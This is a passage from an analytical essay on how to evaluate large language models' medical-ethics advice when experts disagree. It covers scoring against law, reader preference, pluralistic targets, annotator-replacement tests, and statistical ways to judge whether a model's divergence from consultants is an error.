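When a model is scored against the law, researchers can look up the answer. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, took 168 articles from Chinese laws and regulations on reproduction and had a language model write questions about them. Two ethics scholars reviewed the 1,122 questions and kept 986. Eight models answered them, and an automatic scorer flagged an open-ended answer as risky if it contradicted the rules, encouraged something illegal or unsafe, or left out a necessary warning. The share of risky answers ranged from 3.75% for the largest version of DeepSeek-R1 to 29.91% for a much smaller one.

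The scorer was right about 90% of the time on one of its two risk criteria and 88% on the other. That is accurate enough to support a difference as large as the one between 3.75% and 29.91%, but not to establish that the best model was safer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 4.75%.

A perfect score on this test means the advice complies with Chinese rules. One of these rules allows doctors to use a donor's sperm to impregnate at most five women. Other countries set different limits, so advice that is correct elsewhere could count as risky here. Xu and colleagues chose local rules because standards for reproductive medicine vary so much between countries.

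Scoring a model against the law is a good way to catch clear failures. One of the better models encouraged an infertile couple who wanted the wife's brother to donate the sperm. But the law often permits more than one option, as it did for the premature baby in VALUEPRISM, so a model can comply fully and still give bad advice. Professional guidance may not help choose between the legal options, since the 1993 survey found most published guidelines too equivocal to use.

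### What readers prefer

Meincke and colleagues took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 answer them in Appiah's style. Readers who didn't know which answer was whose found GPT-4's more useful in 53.7% of comparisons, compared with 46.8% among readers who knew. Both groups read the same texts, so knowing the sources lowered GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points.

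A perfect score would mean every reader preferred the model's advice to the advice it was compared with. It wouldn't show that the model's advice was right, or even that the two answers recommended different things. As Meincke and colleagues note, readers were also judging how well each answer was written.

Readers may favour definite answers too. In four dilemmas, people who had read the advice chose the AI less often than people who only said which source they would prefer. Appiah's advice on these dilemmas gave clear directions, while GPT-4's was more abstract. If readers generally prefer definite answers, a model could lose points for correctly explaining that two options are acceptable. But the dilemmas were about everyday problems such as infidelity and unattended beach gear, so the results may not apply in hospitals.

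### Range, perspective and split

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three targets for questions on which people reasonably disagree. The first is Overton pluralism, in which a model presents all the reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. To measure Overton pluralism, researchers could survey people, group their answers, drop those with too little support and check which of the rest appear in the model's response.

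A model earns a perfect score by giving every defensible option and no others. If researchers reward only inclusion, a model can do well by listing everything, so they also have to penalise indefensible options. Even then, a response can create false balance by giving a marginal view as much space as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. Someone must still decide what counts as defensible, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that this is a different question from how often people give an answer. Developers can at least train for this target. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to teach even a small model to present several perspectives.

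A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user specifies. In a hospital, that could be the patient's own. If she values time at home more than a longer life, the model should work out which treatment fits that preference. A perfect score means the model's advice always follows from the stated values, but the score can mislead if those values are too crude. A model given only a patient's religion may base its advice on a stereotype of that religion's members. Researchers also need to check that the advice changes in the right way, since a model can respond to a patient's values and still misapply them.

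A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. This is useful for piloting a survey of physicians, where 72% of simulated respondents should continue treatment if 72% of real ones would. It doesn't suit advice to one patient, who would have a 28% chance of hearing the minority recommendation whatever her values, and might hear the opposite if she asked again. Sorensen and colleagues add that such a model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

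To avoid depending on which physician is asked, a model can estimate how physicians split, for instance that about seven in ten would continue treatment. Researchers can score that estimate with log loss. Even with a perfect estimate, the patient would learn only what physicians think, not which option is better for her.

Researchers can also describe a model's choices without scoring them. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* uses 208 cases, each with two defensible options and no answer key, and reports which values 11 models favoured. Overall, all 11 put justice first, mostly in the sense of dividing resources equally. But they favoured justice when a committee was deciding and gave more weight to autonomy or beneficence when a patient or clinician was. Committees were the decision-makers in about 60% of the cases with an identifiable decision-maker, so the overall preference for justice may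 partly reflect the choice of cases.

### How many experts stand behind the answers

| Evaluation | Target | Experts | Agreement between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelenski | Exam key | Not stated | Not reported |
| Mugu and colleagues | Panel majority | 5 physicians | Kappa 0.77 |
| Hong and colleagues | Rubric | 12 reviewers, at least 2 per item | 96% on the considerations |
| Xu and colleagues | Chinese rules | 2 ethics scholars | Not reported |
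| Meincke and colleagues | Readers' preference | 1 columnist, as the rival | Not applicable |

The description "12 reviewers" may overstate their expertise, since eight were medical postgraduates and four were practising physicians. The missing figure matters less for the Chinese test than for the exam questions, because anyone can check a question about a rule against the rule itself.

### Comparing a model with one more expert

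A hospital may want to know whether a model does as well as another consultant would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced a test in which researchers leave out each expert in turn and see whether that expert or the model agrees better with the rest.

Suppose three of five consultants would stop treatment, two would continue, and the model's answer is to stop. If the researchers leave out one of the two who would continue, the model matches three of the remaining four consultants (75%), while the omitted consultant matches one (25%). If they leave out one of the three who would stop, the others split 2–2, so that consultant and the model both match 50%.

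For each consultant, the researchers calculate across all cases how often the model did at least as well as she did and how often she did at least as well as the model. The model counts as beating her if its rate is significantly higher than her rate minus an allowance, and it passes the test if it beats at least half of the consultants. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three experts and say that 50 to 100 cases are usually enough.

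The allowance makes the test more lenient than it sounds. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing experts saves more money. With an allowance of 0.2, a model could do worse than each consultant in 20 of 100 cases, better in 12, tie in the rest and still pass. Lower cost may justify this for routine labelling, but it is a poor reason to accept worse advice about a patient. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance to zero when testing whether a model outperforms people.

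A model that always gives the majority verdict provably gets the best possible result on this test. The test therefore has the same weakness as the majority target, because it rewards the model for giving the majority's answer on a divided case.

Consultants rarely all judge the same cases. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this situation. It repeatedly draws a few human verdicts on each case, usually three, replaces one with the model's and checks whether agreement falls. By default, the model passes if disagreement grows by no more than 10%. With VALUEPRISM's kappa of 0.244 between physicians, the model could pass even if the panel's kappa fell to about 0.17. Because the model is in two of the three pairs on each panel, its own kappa with physicians could be as low as 0.13. With two equally common options, it would then match a physician about 57% of the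 time, compared with 62% for two physicians.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a model that answered at random began to pass when agreement was below 0.1. They also warn that the test can't detect mistakes the model shares with the human raters. It can also miss disagreements with a minority. When they used safety ratings of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of raters, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. A hospital could run the test separately for physicians, nurses and chaplains.

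OpenAI checked the automatic grader in HealthBench, its 2025 test of health advice, by comparing the grader's agreement with physicians to physicians' agreement with each other. This comparison shows whether the grader can stand in for a physician, but not whether its criteria are right.

Hong and colleagues made a similar comparison for PrinciplismQA. Three clinical experts graded 480 responses, with an intraclass correlation of 0.67. The automatic grader's correlation with the experts' average was 0.71, and Hong and colleagues concluded that it slightly surpassed human consistency. But by the Spearman–Brown formula, one expert would reach about 0.73 against the average of the other two. The automatic grader therefore did about as well as one more expert would, and its correlation was well below the 0.92 or so that a perfect grader could reach against the average of all three.

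### A test that allows for disagreement

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to test a model on 60 vignettes and recruits 40 consultants. Each consultant reads every vignette alone, marks all the options she considers permissible, recommends one and briefly explains why. The researchers randomly divide the consultants into a sorting panel and a scoring panel of 20 each.

A case counts as clear if at least 17 of the 20 members of the sorting panel (85%) recommend the same option, and as contested otherwise. Some cases will end up in the wrong group by chance. If 72% of consultants in general favour an option, at least 17 of 20 will choose it about 15% of the time. Using separate panels to sort the cases and estimate the ceiling keeps this chance agreement from also inflating the ceiling.

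On the clear cases, the researchers score the model's verdict against that of each member of the scoring panel. Suppose there are 24 clear cases, and on average 88% of the panel choose the most popular option. The highest possible score is then 88%. If the model scores 85%, it probably gave the less popular answer in just one case, because each such answer lowers the score by about three points. A reader who saw only the 85% might think the model got four cases wrong.

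On the 36 contested cases, the researchers ask the model which options are defensible and why, instead of scoring its verdict. An option counts as defensible if at least a quarter of the scoring panel marked it permissible and a lawyer and a clinician find no legal or factual mistake in the case for it. For example, 18 of the 20 panel members might accept another week of dialysis, 13 might accept stopping now, and two might accept continuing indefinitely. If the lawyer and clinician find no mistakes, the first two options are defensible. A model that lists another week and continuing indefinitely has found one of the two defensible options, and half of its list is defensible. The one-quarter cut-off is arbitrary, so the researchers should also show the results for a higher and a lower one.

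The researchers score the reasoning with a rubric built from the scoring panel's explanations. Two other consultants then grade a mix of responses written by the model and by consultants, without knowing which are which. The researchers need to report how well the two graders agree, because raters agreed poorly on the quality of real consultations.

The published result could look like this, with invented figures:

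| | Clear cases | Contested cases |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 24 | 36 |
| Size of scoring panel | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement on the verdict | 80% | 52% |
| Model's verdict score | 85% | not scored |
| Ceiling for the verdict score | 88% | not applicable |
| Defensible options the model found | not scored | 70% |
| Share of the model's options that were defensible | not scored | 90% |
| Reasoning score, model | not scored | 68% |
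| Reasoning score, consultants | not scored | 65% |
| Agreement between graders (ICC) | not applicable | 0.60 |

The researchers shouldn't average the two columns into one score, because good discussion of contested cases could then offset unsafe verdicts on clear ones. They also shouldn't publish the first column alone. Consultants split on 36 of these 60 cases, and a hospital that saw only the 85% score wouldn't learn how the model handles those 36.

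## Deciding when a model's divergence is an error

When a model and a hospital's consultants give different verdicts on a case, the model may be wrong, the consultants may be wrong, or both verdicts may be defensible. People often assume the model is wrong. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants who disagreed with an AI model about a moral choice tended to think the model was under-trained. One participant who disagreed with a group of people wondered instead "whether my position was rational and not cruel".

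A fairer approach is to look first for mistakes that anyone can confirm, and to use expert opinion only for the questions those checks don't settle.

### Errors that need no moral consensus

Suppose a model recommends stopping an unconscious man's dialysis when all the consultants would continue it. The model may have invented a court ruling or relied on an outdated guideline. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* lists both among the known faults of language models in medicine. Someone can check the ruling and the guideline without deciding whether the dialysis should continue.

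The same applies to the law. A model makes an error if it tells the family that the law requires stopping treatment when it doesn't, but not if it states the law correctly and argues that it is unjust. A hospital still can't act on advice to break the law. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* recommends building ethics guidelines and local law into medical models as hard constraints. That should prevent some illegal advice, but it could also prevent a model from pointing out that a guideline is mistaken.

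A verdict based on a false premise may still be right, so the hospital should correct the premise and ask the model again. If the model now recommends continuing, the mistake explained the divergence. If it still recommends stopping, the divergence needs further checks.

Misreadings are harder to spot, because a model can write fluently about a case and still be answering a different one. In *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025), researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York looked for misreadings by altering well-known puzzles and ethics cases. In one dilemma, religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. The researchers changed the case so that the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in an accident, and the surgeon says,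 "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother. When the researchers stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

Consultants disagree about when doctors may overrule parents, but recognizing that these parents had agreed doesn't require a position on that question. The hospital's announcement gives no error rates, and the models it describes are more than a year old.

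Newer models have made similar mistakes on riddles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30 popular riddles and an altered version of each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the answer involves no trick. The models solved 84.9% of the originals but only 50.7% of the altered versions. A hundred people did better on the altered versions, solving 80.5% of them and 50.5% of the originals.

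The more closely a model could recite an original riddle, the less often it solved the altered one. But remembering the original doesn't make the mistake inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each recite 43% of the originals almost word for word, yet Opus scored about 30% on the altered versions and Gemini about 91%. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, which might have helped, and developers have released stronger models since. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) had found the same fault in older models with altered logic puzzles, and more structured prompts reduced it but did not remove it.

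A hospital can use this method on a real divergence by changing the fact that supposedly decided the case. If the model recommends stopping dialysis because of what the man once told his daughter, the hospital can remove that conversation from the case description and ask again. Getting the same recommendation again wouldn't prove much, since other facts may be enough to support it. But if the model still cites the conversation, it has misread the case.

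### Verdicts that change for no good reason

A model's verdict is also suspect if it changes with a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the day of the week. If only one option is right, one of its two answers is wrong. If both are permissible, neither answer is wrong, but the model had no good reason to prefer one.

Models also change their answers when asked about the same case again, so a flip can be blamed on a changed detail only if changing it causes more flips than repeating the question. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and made small edits, such as changing a trivial detail or deleting a sentence. After the edits, 7.5% of the verdicts from four models released in 2024 and 2025 changed. Because the models had given inconsistent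 verdicts on 4% to 13% of the unedited dilemmas, van Nuenen and Sachdeva concluded that most of the flips were noise.

Their comparison probably overstates the noise. The 4% to 13% is how often three runs of the same dilemma failed to match, while a flip means that one run of the edited dilemma differed from the most common of the three original verdicts. If a model wavers between two verdicts, rerunning the unedited dilemma would produce flips only a third to two-thirds as often as three runs fail to match. The average noise rate therefore drops from 8.3% to about 3–6%, below the 7.5% flip rate after the edits. For GPT-4.1, the steadiest model, it drops to 1.3–2.6%, compared with 7.3% after the edits. So irrelevant edits probably did change some verdicts, unless the deleted sentences mattered more than they seemed to.

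Retelling the dilemma from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, far more than noise could explain. Some of those changes may be reasonable, because a neutral description deserves more trust than a narrator's defence of his own conduct. Before running a test like this, researchers need to decide which details are irrelevant and why.

An easy test is to change the order of the answer options, since nobody thinks it matters morally. Changes to patients' demographic details are harder to interpret, because age, for example, can be a good reason for a different treatment. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, a study of dental X-rays, adding such details changed the treatment plan in 9.0% of comparisons for GPT-5.4, 4.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A similar test for ethics cases could change only the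 patient's income and keep the medical facts and the patient's wishes fixed.

### Divergence from a near-unanimous panel

If the model has its facts right and gives a stable answer, the next question is how many experts disagree with it. Unanimity on a small panel is weaker evidence than it looks. If a share *d* of all experts would dissent on a case, a random panel of *n* will be unanimous for the leading answer with probability (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate of dissent that is still reasonably compatible with a unanimous panel, the 95% upper bound:

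$$d = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Experts on the panel, all in agreement | Share of all such experts who might still dissent |
|---|---|
| 4 | up to 53% |
| 12 | up to 22% |
| 25 | up to 11% |
| 59 | up to 5% |

If 25 out of 25 consultants would continue dialysis, as many as one in nine of all consultants might still stop it. A model that recommends stopping could therefore be giving a professional opinion that few consultants hold. The four professors who set the answers for Sokol's test of professional boundaries could all have agreed even if half of their colleagues would have answered differently. Such wide disagreement is unlikely because published guidance for doctors covers many of the same questions, but agreement among four professors would not be enough to rule it out.

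The bound assumes that the panel is a random sample, so it is too low when the consultants trained together or work at the same hospital. Cases can also look clearer than they are if researchers select them because the vote was unanimous. If 10% of experts would dissent in each of 100 cases, a panel of 25 would still be unanimous in about seven of them. A new panel of the same size would probably have at least one dissenter in most of those seven.

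One departure from a unanimous panel of 25 is therefore a good reason to withhold the model's advice and ask the model to justify it, but it isn't enough evidence to call the verdict an error.

### A pattern over many clear cases

Several departures tell us more than one. Suppose a hospital has 20 clear cases, and a typical expert departs from the leading answer in 5% of them. We would expect such an expert to depart once. If the departures are independent, the probability of four or more is

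$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{20}{i}\,0.05^i\,0.95^{20-i} \approx 0.016$$

A model that departs four times is therefore unlikely to be behaving like a typical expert.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the 20 cases are really five kinds of case with four versions of each, such as four refusals of blood, an expert who dissents on one refusal will probably dissent on all four. With a 5% chance of dissenting on each kind, an expert's chance of at least four departures is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%, so the same four departures would be unremarkable.

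Testing many models also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a hospital tests 12 models that all behave like typical experts and depart independently of one another, there is about an 18% chance that at least one will depart four or more times.

A better method, which needs no such formula, is to compare the model with individual consultants. For each consultant, the hospital can count how often she departed from the leading answer among her colleagues across the same 20 cases. If three of 25 consultants departed four times, as the model did, the model is unusual but still similar to some experts. If no consultant departed more than twice, the model is behaving differently from all of them.

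The direction of the model's departures from the consensus matters as much as their number. Four scattered departures could have four different causes. If all four favoured treatment over a competent patient's refusal, the model probably gives refusals too little weight, and the hospital can test this with new refusal cases. The pattern alone doesn't prove the model wrong, since a reformer would also depart from the consensus repeatedly in one direction.

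### Divergence when experts are split

If 18 of 25 physicians would continue treatment and seven would stop, we can't conclude from the count alone that a model made an error by recommending either option. The physicians may disagree because some are mistaken, because they rank values in different but defensible ways, or because they lacked a fair process.

A model can still be wrong about how settled the question is. Seven physicians share the recommendation to stop, but the claim that no responsible doctor would continue is false, and a family who believed it might never ask for a second opinion.

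Numerical confidence is harder to judge. Mitsuyama and colleagues asked five models how sure they were that their answers to 60 ethics cases were correct. The models' median confidence ranged from 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.95 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although pairs of models disagreed on about a fifth of the cases. That disagreement suggests overconfidence but doesn't prove it. If every case has one right answer and the majority always found it, the models' average accuracy could have been 86% to 90%, above their average confidence of about 83%.

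The argument that the models are overconfident is stronger on cases where they split three to two. If there is one right answer, at most three of the five models can be correct, so an average confidence above 60% on those cases would be too high. If both answers are defensible, it isn't clear what 95% confidence in being correct would mean. Asking the model how physicians would divide avoids this problem.

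Consistently favouring one value can also be an error, even if each verdict is defensible on its own. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, beneficence made up 67.6% of GPT-5.2's value profile, compared with 28.6% for the physicians. The figure for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 68.7%, so the tendency persisted after an update. The exact shares depend on disputed tags, but a model with this tendency would often favour medical benefit over what the patient wants.

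A model that always gives the most popular answer can be expected to exaggerate the majority's priorities. If physicians favoured the patient's wishes by 60% to 40% in each of 20 cases, the model would favour those wishes in all 20. It would appear to give autonomy more weight than nearly all of the physicians do, even though it agreed with the majority every time. This effect can't explain GPT-5.2's profile, which leans away from the physicians' priorities.

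According to *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, good clinical practice works with each patient's values and does not impose a single ethical stance. Researchers could test whether a model does this by writing pairs of cases that are identical except that one patient most wants to live longer and the other most wants to be at home. If the model recommends the same aggressive treatment to both patients in every pair, its own leaning is overriding their values. Physicians could agree that this is a mistake even if they disagree about which option they would choose themselves.

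### When the model may be right

The hardest case is when the experts nearly all agree, no check has found a mistake, and the model still disagrees. Scoring would count the model's verdict as wrong, but the experts could be wrong instead.

A good reason to defer to the experts is that they have dealt with similar patients and had to defend their advice to colleagues and families. If many of them reached the same verdict separately, one new argument against it is more likely to have a hidden flaw than nearly all of them are to have made the same mistake. *Moral Experts, Deference & Disagreement* (2018) describes a similar assumption behind asking for a consultation, that the bioethicist has knowledge and skills that can improve other people's thinking. It also raises the question of how a non-expert could identify a moral expert, which is just as difficult when the candidate is a model.

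The strength of this argument depends on how often each side is right. Suppose each case has two options, one of them right, and the errors of the consensus and the model are independent. If the consensus is right 95% of the time and the model 90%, then when they disagree, the probability that the consensus is right is

$$\frac{0.95\times0.10}{0.95\times0.10+0.05\times0.90} \approx 0.68$$

So a model that is only slightly less reliable than the experts would be right in about a third of the cases where it disagrees with them. Deferring to the experts would still be the better choice, but it would often be wrong.

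But nobody knows these accuracies. A model with the figures above would match the consensus in 86% of cases. It would also match in 86% if the accuracies were reversed, with the model right 95% of the time and the consensus 90%, but the consensus would then be right in only 32% of the disagreements. We therefore can't use the rate of agreement to decide which to believe when they disagree.

The argument against automatic deference is that experts have agreed and been wrong. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Dennis Novack and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to the staff of a university hospital in 1979, and 97% of those who replied preferred to tell them. A model trained on the 1961 answers would have learned to recommend hiding the diagnosis, while a model that recommended telling patients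 would have matched only about 10% of the doctors.

The change of opinion doesn't by itself prove that the later doctors were right. The surveys covered different hospitals, only 264 of the 699 people asked in 1979 replied, and better treatments had made the news less hopeless. The people surveyed were also doctors, not ethics consultants, who hardly existed in 1961. But the older practice relied partly on the belief that patients didn't want to know, and surveys of patients had already found that most did. An adviser who pointed this out would have had good evidence against a near consensus.

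Today's consultants could also share a blind spot, especially since bioethicists differ from much of the public on questions such as abortion. *AI as IA* (2025) discusses a proposal by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu for a moral AI adviser that is better informed than any human moral expert. Such an adviser would sometimes have to disagree with the experts in order to correct them. This is a reason not to treat every divergence as an error, but it doesn't show that any existing model is such an adviser.

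### Evidence that could count for the model

The best evidence for the model's verdict is a false premise in the experts' reasoning. Suppose the consultants would keep a patient on a feeding tube because they believe removing it would cause painful hunger, and the model's output cites research that patients in her condition don't feel hunger. A clinician can check the research. If it is sound and the consultants had no other reason to keep the tube in, they should change their verdict.

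Verdicts that the experts already hold can also support a model's divergent answer. Suppose consultants agree that a competent man may have his ventilator turned off, but nearly all of them would refuse a request from a woman in a similar situation to turn off her pacemaker. The model recommends honouring both requests. If the consultants can't name a morally relevant difference between the cases, they have a reason to change one of their verdicts. The inconsistency doesn't show which one, because they could resolve it by refusing the ventilator request too. But few would accept that, which gives the model's position some support.

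The third kind of evidence is that experts accept the model's reasons without knowing where they came from. The review must be blind because knowing the source affects judgments, as it did when readers compared GPT-4 with a *New York Times* columnist. *A moral Turing test* had 153 participants guess whether moral judgments came from a person or a model. Researchers should have their reviewers guess too, since a review isn't blind if reviewers can recognize the model by its style.

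*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) offers a small precedent for this kind of review. In that study, models found moral language in many posts that human annotators had marked as having none. An independent expert reviewed a selection of posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators, and agreed with the models' labels in most cases. This support is weak because it comes from one expert and a hand-picked sample. Recognising moral language is also easier than deciding whether to stop dialysis.

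Another weakness of blind acceptance is that a fluent model may be able to argue well for anything. One participant in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* had thought an act categorically wrong until the model described the situation as ambiguous. To control for this, researchers can have the model write an equally polished argument for a verdict that it does not hold and the experts reject. If eight of 20 reviewers change their minds after reading the model's real argument and seven do so after reading the other, the result shows little except that the model is persuasive. If only one does so after reading the other, the experts have good reason to reconsider.

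A model's consistency counts for little here, and so does agreement from similar models.

### The cost of each mistake

If a hospital or developer calls a defensible view an error, the developer may train it out of the model. Families would then stop hearing about an option that some good consultants would recommend. If the model was right and the experts were wrong, training would also remove the objection that might have led the experts to notice their mistake.

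Excusing a model's error can directly harm patients, and the harm could spread quickly if many patients rely on the same model. Attributing the error to disagreement among ethicists is particularly dangerous when the model has misread a chart.

We can compare the two costs with a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that the divergence is an error, *M* the cost of excusing a real error and *F* the cost of treating a defensible view as one. Acting against the divergence has the lower expected cost when

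$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If excusing an error would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the hospital should act once the probability of error passes 10%. That threshold rises to 80% if a false alarm would do four times as much harm as excusing an error.

The threshold for treating a divergence as an error therefore depends on what will be done about it. Having a consultant review the model's advice before the family sees it takes perhaps an hour, so even a small chance of error justifies it when a life is at stake. Retraining the model affects every later case and could remove a correct minority view, so it requires much stronger evidence. In the earlier example, the consensus had a 68% chance of being right when the model disagreed, so the hospital should have a consultant review the advice, but the developer should not yet use the case to correct the model.

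A hospital should need less doubt to hold back a model's advice when following it would be irreversible. If the model recommends turning off a ventilator tonight and the consultants would try another week, a mistake by the model would be permanent, so modest doubt should be enough to hold back the advice. If the positions are reversed, following the model usually leaves time to find out who is right. But a week of intensive care can be painful, and if the patient has clearly refused it, the delay is a serious harm.
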